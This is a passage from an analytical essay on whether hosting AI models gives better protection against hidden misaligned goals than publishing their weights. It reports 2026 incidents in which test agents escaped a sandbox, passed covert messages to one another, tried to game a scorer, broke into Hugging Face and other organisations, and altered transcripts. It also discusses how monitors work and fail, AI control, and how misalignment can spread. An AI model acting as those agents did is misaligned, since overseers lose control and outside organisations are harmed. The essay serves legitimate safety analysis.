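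That decision affected a small number of accounts. Acting on similar doubt about a hidden goal would be much harder for a host, because it might have to withdraw the model from everyone. A host may therefore need much better evidence to act against its own model than to ban a customer.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were responsible for the best-documented incident of 2026. In July the company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters to measure the models' full ability.

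Some of the 898 tasks were apparently impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a server that supplied them with software packages. They looked for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production systems and took credentials and private data.

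Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security signals. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face reported an attack by an autonomous agent system but could not identify the model behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alarm because agents had broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. It had seen the attack without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI, as the host, had the agents' records but took nine days from the first break-in to connect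 them with the attack.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses how much OpenAI had missed. Agents began leaving each other notes on the package server on 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using these notes and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the server crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline that day and fixed the flaws they had found. The company resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

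Somebody at OpenAI had therefore seen signs of the problem more than six weeks before the attack. The company says that the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July. More logging wouldn't have helped with that, since the failure was in deciding what the evidence meant and who needed to hear about it.

These dates come mostly from OpenAI, and METR's investigation did not cover how the company detected or handled the incident. But the account is unflattering to OpenAI, and it fits iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which cites unnamed sources who said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained.

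OpenAI also had trouble finding every copy of the main model involved, although all of them ran on its own systems. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July the company shut down another version, which had been receiving little traffic.

### How long discovery took

Detection lag is the time between a model's harmful act and its discovery by someone who can stop the model. Hugging Face could remove the attackers from its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop the agents, so the lag that matters for recall is the time the developer takes to discover the act.

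Anthropic's lag was longer. Its models had broken into three real organisations, and Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest case to April. Anthropic began rereading the records of its cyber tests on 23 July, after learning of OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all such tests the same day. It had identified the three cases by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. According to the same article, the models were taking part in hacking exercises and mistook systems on the internet for part of the exercise. Chan (2026), *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that the review covered more than 141,000 test runs.

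OpenAI also did not learn until August that on 18 June its agents had probed the portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people.

| Incident | Date of act | Who noticed | Detection lag for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models broke into three organisations | Earliest in April | Anthropic, 24 July | At least 12 weeks for the earliest |
| OpenAI agents probed the Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI learned of it in August | At least 6 weeks |
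| OpenAI agents took over the company's package server | 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool, 27 June | 1 day to an alert, 9 days to finding the takeover |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 9 days from the first break-in |
| OpenAI agents took control of a computing cluster at OpenAI | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool, 19 July | Same day |

OpenAI noticed fastest when the agents attacked its own systems. It took longer to notice harm to outsiders, who would probably also suffer most of the damage from a hidden goal in a hosted model.

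The table understates the typical lag because it leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered, however long ago they happened. Anthropic's cases might still be unknown if OpenAI's disclosure hadn't prompted Anthropic to look. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically, which would give a better idea of the usual lag than five cases can. The lag matters because, as the earlier comparison showed, a long one removes much of the benefit of hosting when the harm builds up steadily.

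### From tests to customer use

Most of these incidents involved agents in tests or training, so they are poor evidence of how often hosted products misbehave. The developers had removed safeguards and, in the cyber tests, had asked the models to hack. OpenAI later reran its security test with the instructions and software it uses in Codex, its coding product. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its level under the simpler research set-up. Codex also uses a second model to review an agent's risky actions before the agent carries them out. OpenAI ran this model on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

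OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning used to focus on its employees' use of coding agents, and covered research runs like these less closely. The company has since extended it, and says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. In the most serious cases, it expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

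These figures are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them itself, after learning what the agents had done. A monitor that detects an attack its designers have already studied may miss a different one.

The incidents are some evidence of how well companies notice trouble. OpenAI was already selling one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, though with safeguards that the test version lacked. In a test, a company owns the machines, can read everything and has good reason to expect hacking. If discovery still took days or weeks there, a host shouldn't assume it would be quicker when the work is on its customers' machines and the requests look ordinary.

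The agents in the cyber tests were also easier to catch than a model with a carefully hidden goal would be, because they were trying to pass a test and often wrote that they were cheating. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events in the attack on its systems. A model that left one extra security hole in every few thousand jobs would be much harder to notice.

Customers may notice some faults before the host does. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, described a case, reported by the broadcaster ABC on 10 August, in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. The assistant's user got what they had asked for, so those most likely to complain were the gym and the customer who lost a place, neither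 of whom had an account with the assistant's provider.

OpenAI did better with another internal model, designed to work alone for long periods. After seeing the model misbehave, OpenAI paused its internal use, improved its training and added guardrails, then restored it under monitoring. OpenAI published an account of this the same week it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

Internal use resembles customer use more than a hacking test does, and OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring there. The case is therefore good evidence that a host can catch a misbehaving model when it monitors the setting where the misbehavior happens. It is weaker evidence that a host would pause a popular product, because pausing an internal model inconveniences only the company's staff.

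### What customers' records leave out

A host can see less of its customers' use than of its own tests. Some businesses buy access on terms under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. An automatic filter can still check each request as it passes, but nobody can search the requests later for a kind of fault that the filter's designers hadn't thought of. Anthropic found its three breaches by searching its old records, and a provider that deleted its records after 30 days would have lost the evidence of the earliest one.

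A developer may see less when a cloud company such as Amazon resells its model. Customers send their requests to the reseller, and the developer may have to rely on it to keep records and report anything suspicious. Neither company can then easily make the comparison across all customers that might reveal a slightly raised rate of security holes.

Even complete records can be too numerous to read. The service in the earlier example has 10 million conversations a day, 250 of them harmful. If a monitor catches all 250 but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the rest, it will raise about 10,250 alarms a day, and only one in 41 will be real. Staff who check them will mostly find nothing wrong and may stop checking carefully.

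METR had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 in computing credits to study roughly 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". The researchers had the advantage of knowing that an attack had taken place.

The records may also be false. METR found that agents had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained such alterations, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed changed the final logs its monitors see, so METR may have been reading a different record. Either way, a host needs a log that the model can't write to.

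A model's written reasoning may also leave out its real reason for acting. OpenAI reported a problem of this kind in September 2026 with Astra, its newest flagship model. People can also interpret the same reasoning differently. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the test, while METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They differed even though both had access to the agents' raw reasoning and the agents made little effort to hide their motives from human readers.

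### Watching published weights

The developer of a published model has none of these records, except from copies it hosts itself. It can count downloads, but the count doesn't show what the model is doing. Researchers are working on provenance tools to trace a modified copy back to the model it came from. After an incident, these might help investigators identify the model involved, if they could obtain the copy.

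Casper and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. Staged release can't reveal a fault that appears only after the weights are published.

A bank that runs its own copy of a published model can log every prompt, tool call and line of reasoning, and can read all of it because the data is its own. But it sees only its own 200 jobs. Several banks could pool their records to find an unusually high rate of security holes, if they knew they were using the same model and were willing to show each other the flaws in their software. Large companies that host an open model for many customers could make the comparison more easily, though each would see only its own customers' use.

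Victims can notice an attack whether the model behind it is hosted or published. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion in its own logs, so it would presumably have noticed just as quickly if somebody had been running a published model on a private server. Hosting helped afterwards, because OpenAI could identify the agents as its own and shut them down.

Anthropic's cases favour hosting more strongly. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the break-ins. They found out because the company running the models had kept the records and eventually read them. If the models had run on private computers whose owners kept no logs, those two organisations might never have found out.

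## Risks that hosting adds and open release lowers

The comparisons so far have mostly assumed that a model is equally likely to be misaligned, and does equal harm each month, whether a company hosts it or publishes it. Hosting may increase both the likelihood of misalignment and the monthly harm. It may also make it harder for outsiders to find faults or defend themselves against them.

### One model for hundreds of millions of people

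A popular hosted service runs the same weights for many people at once. OpenAI has reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT, more than 2 million of Codex, and API traffic of over 15 billion tokens (short pieces of text) per minute. This use is spread across several models, but the default model in ChatGPT presumably handles a large share of it.

Copies of one model have the same weights, so if one copy has a hidden goal, they all do. This makes a hundred copies different from a bank's hundred programmers, who make different mistakes and sometimes notice each other's. The companies that signed July's open letter, including Nvidia, warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

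Suppose each model has a 2% chance of having a hidden goal. If every firm uses the same model, there is a 2% chance that all of them are affected. If the firms are split equally among ten models whose chances are independent, the chance that at least one model has a hidden goal rises to about 18%, but each such model affects only a tenth of the firms. The expected number of affected firms is the same in both cases.

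The number of models matters when harm grows faster than the number of firms affected. If thieves empty a tenth of the banks, the others can lend to them, but if thieves empty them all, no bank is left to lend. If harm grows with the square of the share affected, spreading firms across ten models brings about 12% of the expected harm of relying on one. That figure is probably too low, because developers train on similar data and some distil one another's models, so several models might share a fault.

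Scale could also cancel the advantage of recall. In the worked comparison, publishing was nine times as harmful as hosting when harm was steady, so a hosted model that did nine times as much harm per month as a published one would be just as dangerous. If half the harm came in one strike, 1.8 times as much would be enough. The hosted model would then be more dangerous if it had twice as many users as its published version would have had.

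But openly released models can also be used at great scale. The letter's signatories point out that open-source software supports most of the internet. Thousands of firms may build on one popular open model. Each may retrain it for its own purposes without removing a hidden goal, since planted behaviours have survived retraining in experiments. Their copies would look different but share the fault, and no single company could withdraw them all.

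Variety depends on how many different models people use, and publishing a model can raise or lower that number. A cheap, good open model might give firms an alternative to a dominant hosted service or displace several smaller competitors. The danger of scale is therefore an objection to any model becoming dominant. It counts against hosting only if hosting would bring the model more users, or lead to more dangerous uses, than publishing it would.

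### Where the most capable models run

The most capable models are usually hosted. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap on its index, which combines many benchmarks, was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag seems longer for hacking, an ability that would make a hidden goal more dangerous. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, the leading open model on its cyber index in October 2026, scored about as high as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the previous version, GLM-5.2, 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models.

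These figures could be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and faults in those services sometimes lower the scores.

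A developer's newest models usually work inside the company before any customer sees them. An agent on a bank's server can use the bank's computers, while an agent inside an AI company may be able to reach data centres and training code. The agent inside the AI company may also help build its successor, and could then pass on a hidden goal.

A model on a private machine has fewer resources than a hosted one. According to Astral Codex Ten, critics of OpenAI's 2016 plan to be open feared that anyone with a model could become a frontier laboratory. Training now takes so much computing power that people with the weights can use a model but can't improve on it as a large company can. A misaligned copy on a bank's server would likewise struggle to run thousands of copies of itself, unless it could break into other people's machines.

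This is a good reason to worry about hosted models, but it gives a leading developer little reason to publish one. The lag exists largely because the leading developers don't release their best weights. If one of them published its newest model, the lag would end that day, and the company would still have its own copies.

### Dickson and Shlegeris on loss of control

In *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, Dickson (2025) disputes some safety researchers' view that loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is a problem for the laboratories more than for open models. He asked several researchers about this in August 2024, while visiting Constellation, a research centre, and most were much less worried about open models. They expected the strongest models to stay inside the laboratories, so signs of trouble would appear there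 first and the world would have time to act before open models caught up.

Dickson doubts each step. A laboratory that saw signs of trouble might not report them, and researchers don't agree on what evidence would be serious enough. Even if one laboratory raised the alarm, others might go on publishing, and a single powerful open model would pose much the same risk as many. Governments had not promised to stop publication, and he thinks a ban would have to be global to work. When he wrote, Epoch's estimate of the lag was about a year, which he considered too short to reach such an agreement. The estimate is now about four months, which strengthens this part of his argument.

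He mainly fears operators who take no precautions. A company with a valuable model has some reason to keep it under control, even in a race with competitors. But among millions of people with a downloaded model, somebody will give an agent broad powers and leave it unwatched. He mentions ChaosGPT, a primitive agent that an anonymous developer told to try to "destroy humanity" in April 2023. It caused no serious harm, and it was a case of misuse rather than misalignment, but a careless owner could give the same freedom to a model with a hidden goal.

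Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep misaligned AI from doing harm, replied in the comments on the post. His research covers techniques that a developer could use to reduce the risk from its own models, so it has to assume a developer who wants to use them, but he doesn't conclude that all developers will. He also thinks the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have aligned or controlled their models, even while others run misaligned ones without safeguards. The controlled models could help defend against the misaligned ones and compete with them for resources.

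A "controlled" model need not be aligned. Its operator assumes that it might misbehave, limits what it can do and has other software check its actions. Scott Alexander points out that even the big companies haven't solved alignment, so Shlegeris's defence depends for now on controlling the strongest models. The escape of agents from OpenAI's sandbox in July is a reason to doubt that every leading developer can do this yet.

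The two positions are partly compatible. Dickson is right that controls protect nobody from an operator who doesn't use them, and publishing a model creates many more operators. Shlegeris is right that controlling the strongest models matters most, because failing to control them could leave the world without a reliable defence against the weaker ones. Neither argument shows that publishing a given model would make it less dangerous than hosting it.

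Another commenter under Dickson's post pointed out a problem with relying on the lag. Meta published Llama 3 405B in July 2024, before developers knew how to make it write long chains of reasoning. By February 2025, anyone could cheaply train it to do so with about 1,000 examples. A model with a hidden goal that could do little harm at publication may therefore become more dangerous later. Closed models may have advanced further by then, but that helps only if their developers can use the lead to protect people.

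In a February 2026 follow-up, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, Dickson quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo imagines a minor laboratory publishing a model in 2028 that equals the best of early 2027. He suggests, though he is "not confident", that by then vastly more capable systems would be at work in the economy and the military, and could find and stop a terrorist who used the older model.

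Dickson objects that this would take worldwide surveillance of people who use open models, which few AI leaders advocate and no country could impose alone. Kokotajlo's protectors would also be closed models, and if nobody could rule out hidden goals in them, giving them that much power would be a far greater risk than the one they were meant to prevent.

### Misalignment that begins during use

An auditor who examines a model before deployment checks whether it already has a hidden goal. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how a model that is largely benign at that point might become dangerous afterwards.

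The danger begins with one copy of a model in an unusual situation. Suppose a company gives an agent an ambitious real task, with more computing power and access than any test offered, and the agent starts to pursue a large goal of its own as a way of succeeding. The auditors may never have seen this, even without any deception by the model, because the goal arises rarely and only in circumstances they didn't create. Redwood thinks this makes the danger possible in less capable models than a plan to hide a goal throughout training and testing would require.

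The goal then spreads because an agent pursuing something large and distant benefits from recruiting others. Copies of a model don't ordinarily remember one another's conversations, so the agent needs a way to communicate with them. It might leave messages in code that other agents read or on websites they visit. It might also start unauthorized copies of itself on the company's machines, then alter other agents' memory files or system prompts. With access to the servers that run the model, it could change the internal activations of every copy there.

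Redwood considers this the most plausible near-term way for a model's copies to come to work consistently against their developer, but "still quite unlikely right now" because current models are unreliable, poor at long-term planning and easy to notice. It expects these limitations to offer less protection as models improve and companies give agents longer memories.

The process resembles an infection, so the arrangement of agents affects how far a goal spreads. Suppose each affected agent passes its goal to an average of *R* further agents. If *R* is 0.5, one affected agent leads on average to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 affected agents in all. If *R* is 0.9, the total is 10. If *R* is above 1, the goal could spread through most of the agents that share a channel. Redwood gives no such figures, and nobody knows what *R* would be for a real system.

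Ordinary chat offers few channels between conversations, because one customer's conversation doesn't normally feed into another's. The mechanism fits large groups of agents that share code, files and servers over weeks, especially inside the company that developed them. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that such a channel can arise without anyone planning it, when agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages through a package server. But those agents seem to have been trying to understand a test's scorer, so the incident is weaker evidence that a long-term goal would spread through such a channel.

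Redwood cites Grok's "MechaHitler" episode as an example of an odd trait spreading during deployment. The episode is weaker evidence than it appears, because xAI traced the behaviour to old instructions that made Grok echo the posts it was answering. Grok's own posts may have helped keep the behaviour going, but the instructions seem to have started it.

Hosting adds a risk because all customers depend on the same machines. If a misaligned agent gained control of the servers that answer requests, it could change the model's behaviour for every customer. An agent that did the same at a bank running its own copy of a published model would affect only that bank's agents. The chance of misalignment would then differ between hosting and publishing, contrary to the assumption in the proves-too-much reply.

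The difference is easy to exaggerate. A developer that publishes its model will still run a large group of agents internally, with the same channels between them. A company can also run thousands of agents on a published model, perhaps with less monitoring. A goal that spreads only through messages and memory files isn't in the weights, so anyone who notices it can stop the agents, delete those messages and files, and restart from clean copies. That is much easier than removing a hidden goal that training produced, unless the agents have influenced the training of a new model.

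According to Redwood, the risk report for Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the only one that explicitly discussed this kind of spread. Anthropic's main reassurance was that the model wasn't good enough at careful long-term planning. Redwood agreed, but noted that Anthropic left the danger out of its overall risk estimate, and warned that the reassurance would soon stop holding. Redwood argues that companies can't replace it simply by pointing to earlier deployments in which nothing spread, because each new model is more capable than the last. It wants them to assess both a model's aims at the start and how stable those aims remain during use.

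### What outsiders can examine

Outside researchers can do much more with published weights than with a hosted service. They can read the model's internal activations, retrain it and query it as often as they like, without the developer's permission. Several of the experiments on hidden behaviour and repair depended on this access, including the work with Llama that showed how one harmless training step could bring out dangerous answers.

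Governments can test published weights too. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it was released, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Outside testing doesn't require publication, since AISI has tested closed models as well as open ones. These results cover only the models' abilities, not their aims.

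Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, went further in an essay that Dickson quotes. He argued that open models should be significantly safer against unintended harm, including the danger that a model pursues its objectives to people's detriment, because many people can scrutinise them. He said open-source software had historically been more secure for the same reason. But a programmer can read software and see what an instruction does, whereas nobody can yet read a model's aims from its weights. In *AuditBench*, tools that read activations did worse than the best prompting.

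Many audits might make up for weak tools. If ten teams audited a model, each might have a 22.2% chance of finding a hidden goal if there is one, the rate for *AuditBench*'s hardest group. If their chances were independent, at least one team would find it about 92% of the time. If the model had a 10% chance of having a hidden goal before any audits, one clean audit would lower that chance to about 8%, and ten would lower it to about 0.9%.

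It is doubtful, though, that the audits would be independent. Ten teams using the same tools and asking similar questions would tend to overlook the same goals in a model, and in the extreme case people would learn no more from ten audits than from one. Publishing the weights would help most if it attracted people who tried methods that the developer and its usual partners had not thought of.

A host can get some of this benefit without publishing the weights by letting outside teams study them on its own machines, and it could withdraw the model if a team found a problem. But the host would choose the teams and could limit what they did or published, which the developer of an open model can't do to its critics. The open letter's complaint that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect is fair for any host that gives outsiders only ordinary accounts.

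Amodei, writing for Anthropic, disagrees with the letter's claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thinks they are at least as likely to make them harder to develop. But he sees promise in new training methods that might make open models safer, including methods from joint research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio.

Open release may also provide earlier warnings. Many people try to make published models do harm, so the public may learn what models of that ability can do while the damage is still small. A closed model can become very capable before anyone outside the company uses it to do harm. Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly after the first one, so he expects a serious hacking incident to bring restrictions on open weights soon enough to prevent much worse harm.

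He exempts AI takeover from this argument because a superintelligent AI would try not to alert anyone until it was ready. The same applies to a model that hides a goal and waits to act on it. Criminals who misuse an open model would show that it can break into banks, but not whether it would choose to do so when its users were honest.

### Defence with an open model

After July's break-in at Hugging Face, the company tried to analyse the attack logs with a commercially hosted model, which refused on safety grounds, so the company used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and prominent supporter of open models, argues that the case reverses the usual story because a closed model did the damage, another closed model's guardrails obstructed the defence, and an open model helped. Because Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, it didn't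 have to send the logs or the credentials in them to another company.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Amodei also doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

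That disagreement is mainly about misuse, but the Hugging Face case bears on misalignment because the attackers were agents that had gone beyond what their operators intended. An open model, available at once, helped the victim understand harm that a company's own models had caused. A firm with access only to hosted models would have had to persuade a provider to lift its safeguards. Providers could reduce this problem by approving defenders in advance, as some already do for security partners, but a small firm might not be approved.

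A model can help against an attacker and still have a hidden goal. Ng compares a model to a hammer, whose effects depend more on whether people use it responsibly than on how it was made. The comparison suits misuse, but the worry about hidden goals is that a model, unlike a hammer, may have aims of its own. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept its credentials from a provider but not from the model. If GLM-5.2 had been misaligned, the company would have been relying on its own controls to limit what the model could do with those credentials.

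## Whether hosting justifies a lower bar for evidence

When Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, the safety of doing so depended partly on what people already knew about the model and partly on what the company could do if the model misbehaved. The assurance bar for any deployment has the same two parts: the evidence a company gathers beforehand, for example from audits and outside reviews, and its duties afterwards, such as watching for faults and withdrawing or repairing the model if one appears. More of one can make up for less of the other, as when a shop trusts a new cashier after a short interview because somebody counts the till every evening.

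Developers and regulators could set the bar by any of three rules:

- Equal tests: every sufficiently capable model takes the same tests, however its developer offers it.
- Proportionate evidence: a developer needs more evidence to publish a model than to host it, in proportion to what nobody could undo.
- Earned discount: a host may deploy on less evidence than a publisher, but only if it shows that it can detect a fault, withdraw the model and patch it.

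### Equal tests

Amodei's July post for Anthropic comes closest to proposing equal tests, since he wanted to use testing to settle whether open models are riskier. He also welcomed industry proposals to exempt weaker models, such as those from startups and universities.

There is a good case for examining hosted and released models in the same way, because a hidden goal is in the weights, and the weights are the same in both cases. The rule also prevents developers from avoiding examination by keeping the weights private or by publishing them. In *Beyond the Binary*, a paper from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn that the EU could end up scrutinising closed models rigorously while similarly capable open ones get minimal oversight.

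Tests for misuse can also do what Amodei asks of them. Testers can retrain a copy of the model to remove its refusals, as anyone with the weights could, and measure how much it then helps with a cyberattack. They can then measure how much the hosted version helps with its filters on. The difference is a fair measure of how much more help publication would give an attacker.

No comparison of this kind is available for hidden goals. If testers had looked for one in Kimi K3 on 16 July, when Moonshot only hosted it, and again on 27 July, when anybody could download it, they would have tested the same file and, apart from chance, got the same result. Publication changed what Moonshot could do if a hidden goal came to light, and nobody can measure that by questioning the model. A perfect test would make the difference irrelevant by showing that there was no hidden goal. Any other test leaves some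 doubt, and can't show how much more that doubt matters once the weights are published.

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that present tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", and that no amount of investment was likely to solve this in the foreseeable future (quoted in Zhang 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). This is a little too strong, because a clean audit somewhat lowers the chance of a hidden goal. But he is right that it can't prove a system safe.

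Even the tests for misuse are running into this limit. According to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, and it warned that a clear answer might soon be impossible. If that happens, testing could no longer clear a model for release in the way Amodei hopes, and somebody would have to decide how much doubt to tolerate.

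The rule of equal tests doesn't set how much evidence is enough. Hosted and released models could face the same tests but different standards for passing them. Amodei's post is about which tests to use, and the other two rules are about the standard for passing.

### More evidence for what nobody can undo

Tse and colleagues argue for a stricter standard for open weights than for hosted models. They reason that evaluators can judge a hosted model as its provider runs it, with filters and monitoring in place, but must judge a published model by the most that a skilled and well-funded downloader could get out of it. An ability that is tolerable in a hosted model may therefore be intolerable in a published one. They sort proposed releases into three zones. A developer may publish a green model in full, should release a yellow one in stages or to a restricted group, and should suspend the release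 of a red one.

Most of the reasons Tse and colleagues give for accepting more risk from hosted models concern misuse. A host can turn criminals away, but a model with a hidden goal could do harm without a criminal's help. One reason does apply to hidden goals. Downloaders will run a published model in places its developer never imagined, under rules and supervision that vary widely. If a hidden goal has an unusual trigger, one of them may well set it off, and the developer may never hear about it. Tse and colleagues also concede that accepting more risk from hosted models is justified only if their hosts govern themselves effectively. Nobody should take that for granted after OpenAI's slow response to its agents' messages last summer.

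Asking for more evidence about hidden goals may not help, because there may be no more to get. In the earlier worked comparison, where a tenth of the harm came in one strike, one clean audit left a 4.5% chance of a hidden goal. That was low enough to host the model but well above the 1% limit for publishing it. A would-be publisher could try to lower the chance to 1% with more audits.

Suppose, though, that one in five hidden goals is undetectable by any existing method. If 10 of 100 models have a hidden goal, 2 of them will pass any audit. A developer that audits all 100 as thoroughly as possible and discards every model that fails keeps 92, including those 2. A model that passes every audit therefore has a 2/92 chance of having a hidden goal, or about 2.2%, and further audits cannot lower that to 1%.

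In that case the demand for proportionate evidence amounts to a prohibition. Its defenders may accept this and say that the model should wait until the evidence is good enough. But they should then admit that no developer can now supply such evidence, and say what would change their minds. They could also weigh the benefit of publishing a particular model, which is easier to argue about than its hidden goal. If that benefit were worth 3% of the harm the hidden goal could do, the 2.2% would be acceptable.

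The rule that evidence should be "in proportion to what nobody could undo" also applies to hosts, since a hosted model can do irreversible harm too. Under this rule, anyone would need a lot of evidence before hosting a model that could do great harm quickly, so the rule doesn't simply set one bar for publishers and another for hosts.

### A discount the host has to earn

The last rule holds every developer to the publisher's standard of evidence, then lowers that standard for a host that can prove it has the powers hosting is supposed to give. The rule is attractive because people can test for these powers. An inspector can find out how quickly a company notices a fault, for example, whereas nobody knows how to prove that a model has no hidden goal.

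The inspector might, for example, have the host send a small share of its traffic to a version of the model trained to make a harmless but distinctive mistake in payment code, without telling the staff who watch for faults. The inspector would then measure how long they took to notice. The host could also rehearse a withdrawal, including the calls to Amazon and other resellers, and show that it keeps a tested earlier version ready. Rehearsing a patch is harder because retraining can hide a fault instead of removing it, so the inspector would want to see how the host checks its repairs.

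The result could determine how far to lower the bar for hosts. With the figures above, a host that takes one month on average to discover and recall a faulty model could tolerate an 8% chance of a hidden goal. The limit falls to 5% for four months, 2.6% for twelve, and 1.5% for thirty-six. The four-month host could deploy after one clean audit. The twelve-month host would need three clean audits, which would leave a chance of about 2.4% if each further audit catches the same share of the goals that audits can find. The thirty-six-month host could never deploy, because audits can't bring the chance below 2.2%, so it would be in the same position as the publisher.

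These figures depend on assumptions, and a drill can't check the most important one. Planting a mistake that recurs every day shows how quickly a host would notice a steady fault, but not one that stays hidden before it strikes. So a good drill result shouldn't lower the evidence required without limit. An inspector who thinks half the harm might come in a single strike shouldn't give a host much more leeway than a publisher, however quickly the host responds.

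A drill also doesn't show that the company would be willing to act. Staff who withdraw a test version within an hour may hesitate to withdraw a product that earns billions. Legal powers of recall help, but only after the authorities have learned that something is wrong. A host would presumably pass drills it designed itself, so outsiders would have to run them, which a small host may not be able to afford. Requiring such drills could leave the market to a few large hosts, which was one of the worries behind the July letter.

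Developers who publish a model should also be able to qualify for a somewhat lower bar for evidence. If a model is so large that only a dozen companies can run it, and those companies have agreed to stop on notice, the developer has some power to recall it. This power is weaker than a host's, because the agreements don't bind anyone who downloads the file later, but it should still count.

### How hosts now justify their models

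No developer applies any of these rules exactly. The fullest justifications for hosted models are Anthropic's risk reports, which began with a pilot in 2025. Sam Bowman, who led the pilot, said in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that it took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and identified nine typical pathways to catastrophe. He also reported that the usual arguments for safety, based on a model's limited ability, its good aims or the controls around it, were inadequate for today's models.

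Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how such an argument fits together. Experience with earlier models, and the incentives in training, gave no strong reason to expect dangerous goals. The alignment assessment then found no coherent, dangerous goals, though it found limited misalignment that depended on context. Anthropic also argued that the model couldn't have undermined the assessment, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks. The argument depends heavily on this last claim, which directly answers the worry about concealment but will stop being true when models become reliable.

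For later models, Anthropic has relied more on comparison. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, Anthropic says that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new worrying signs. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the resulting rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release in April because of the model's skill at hacking.

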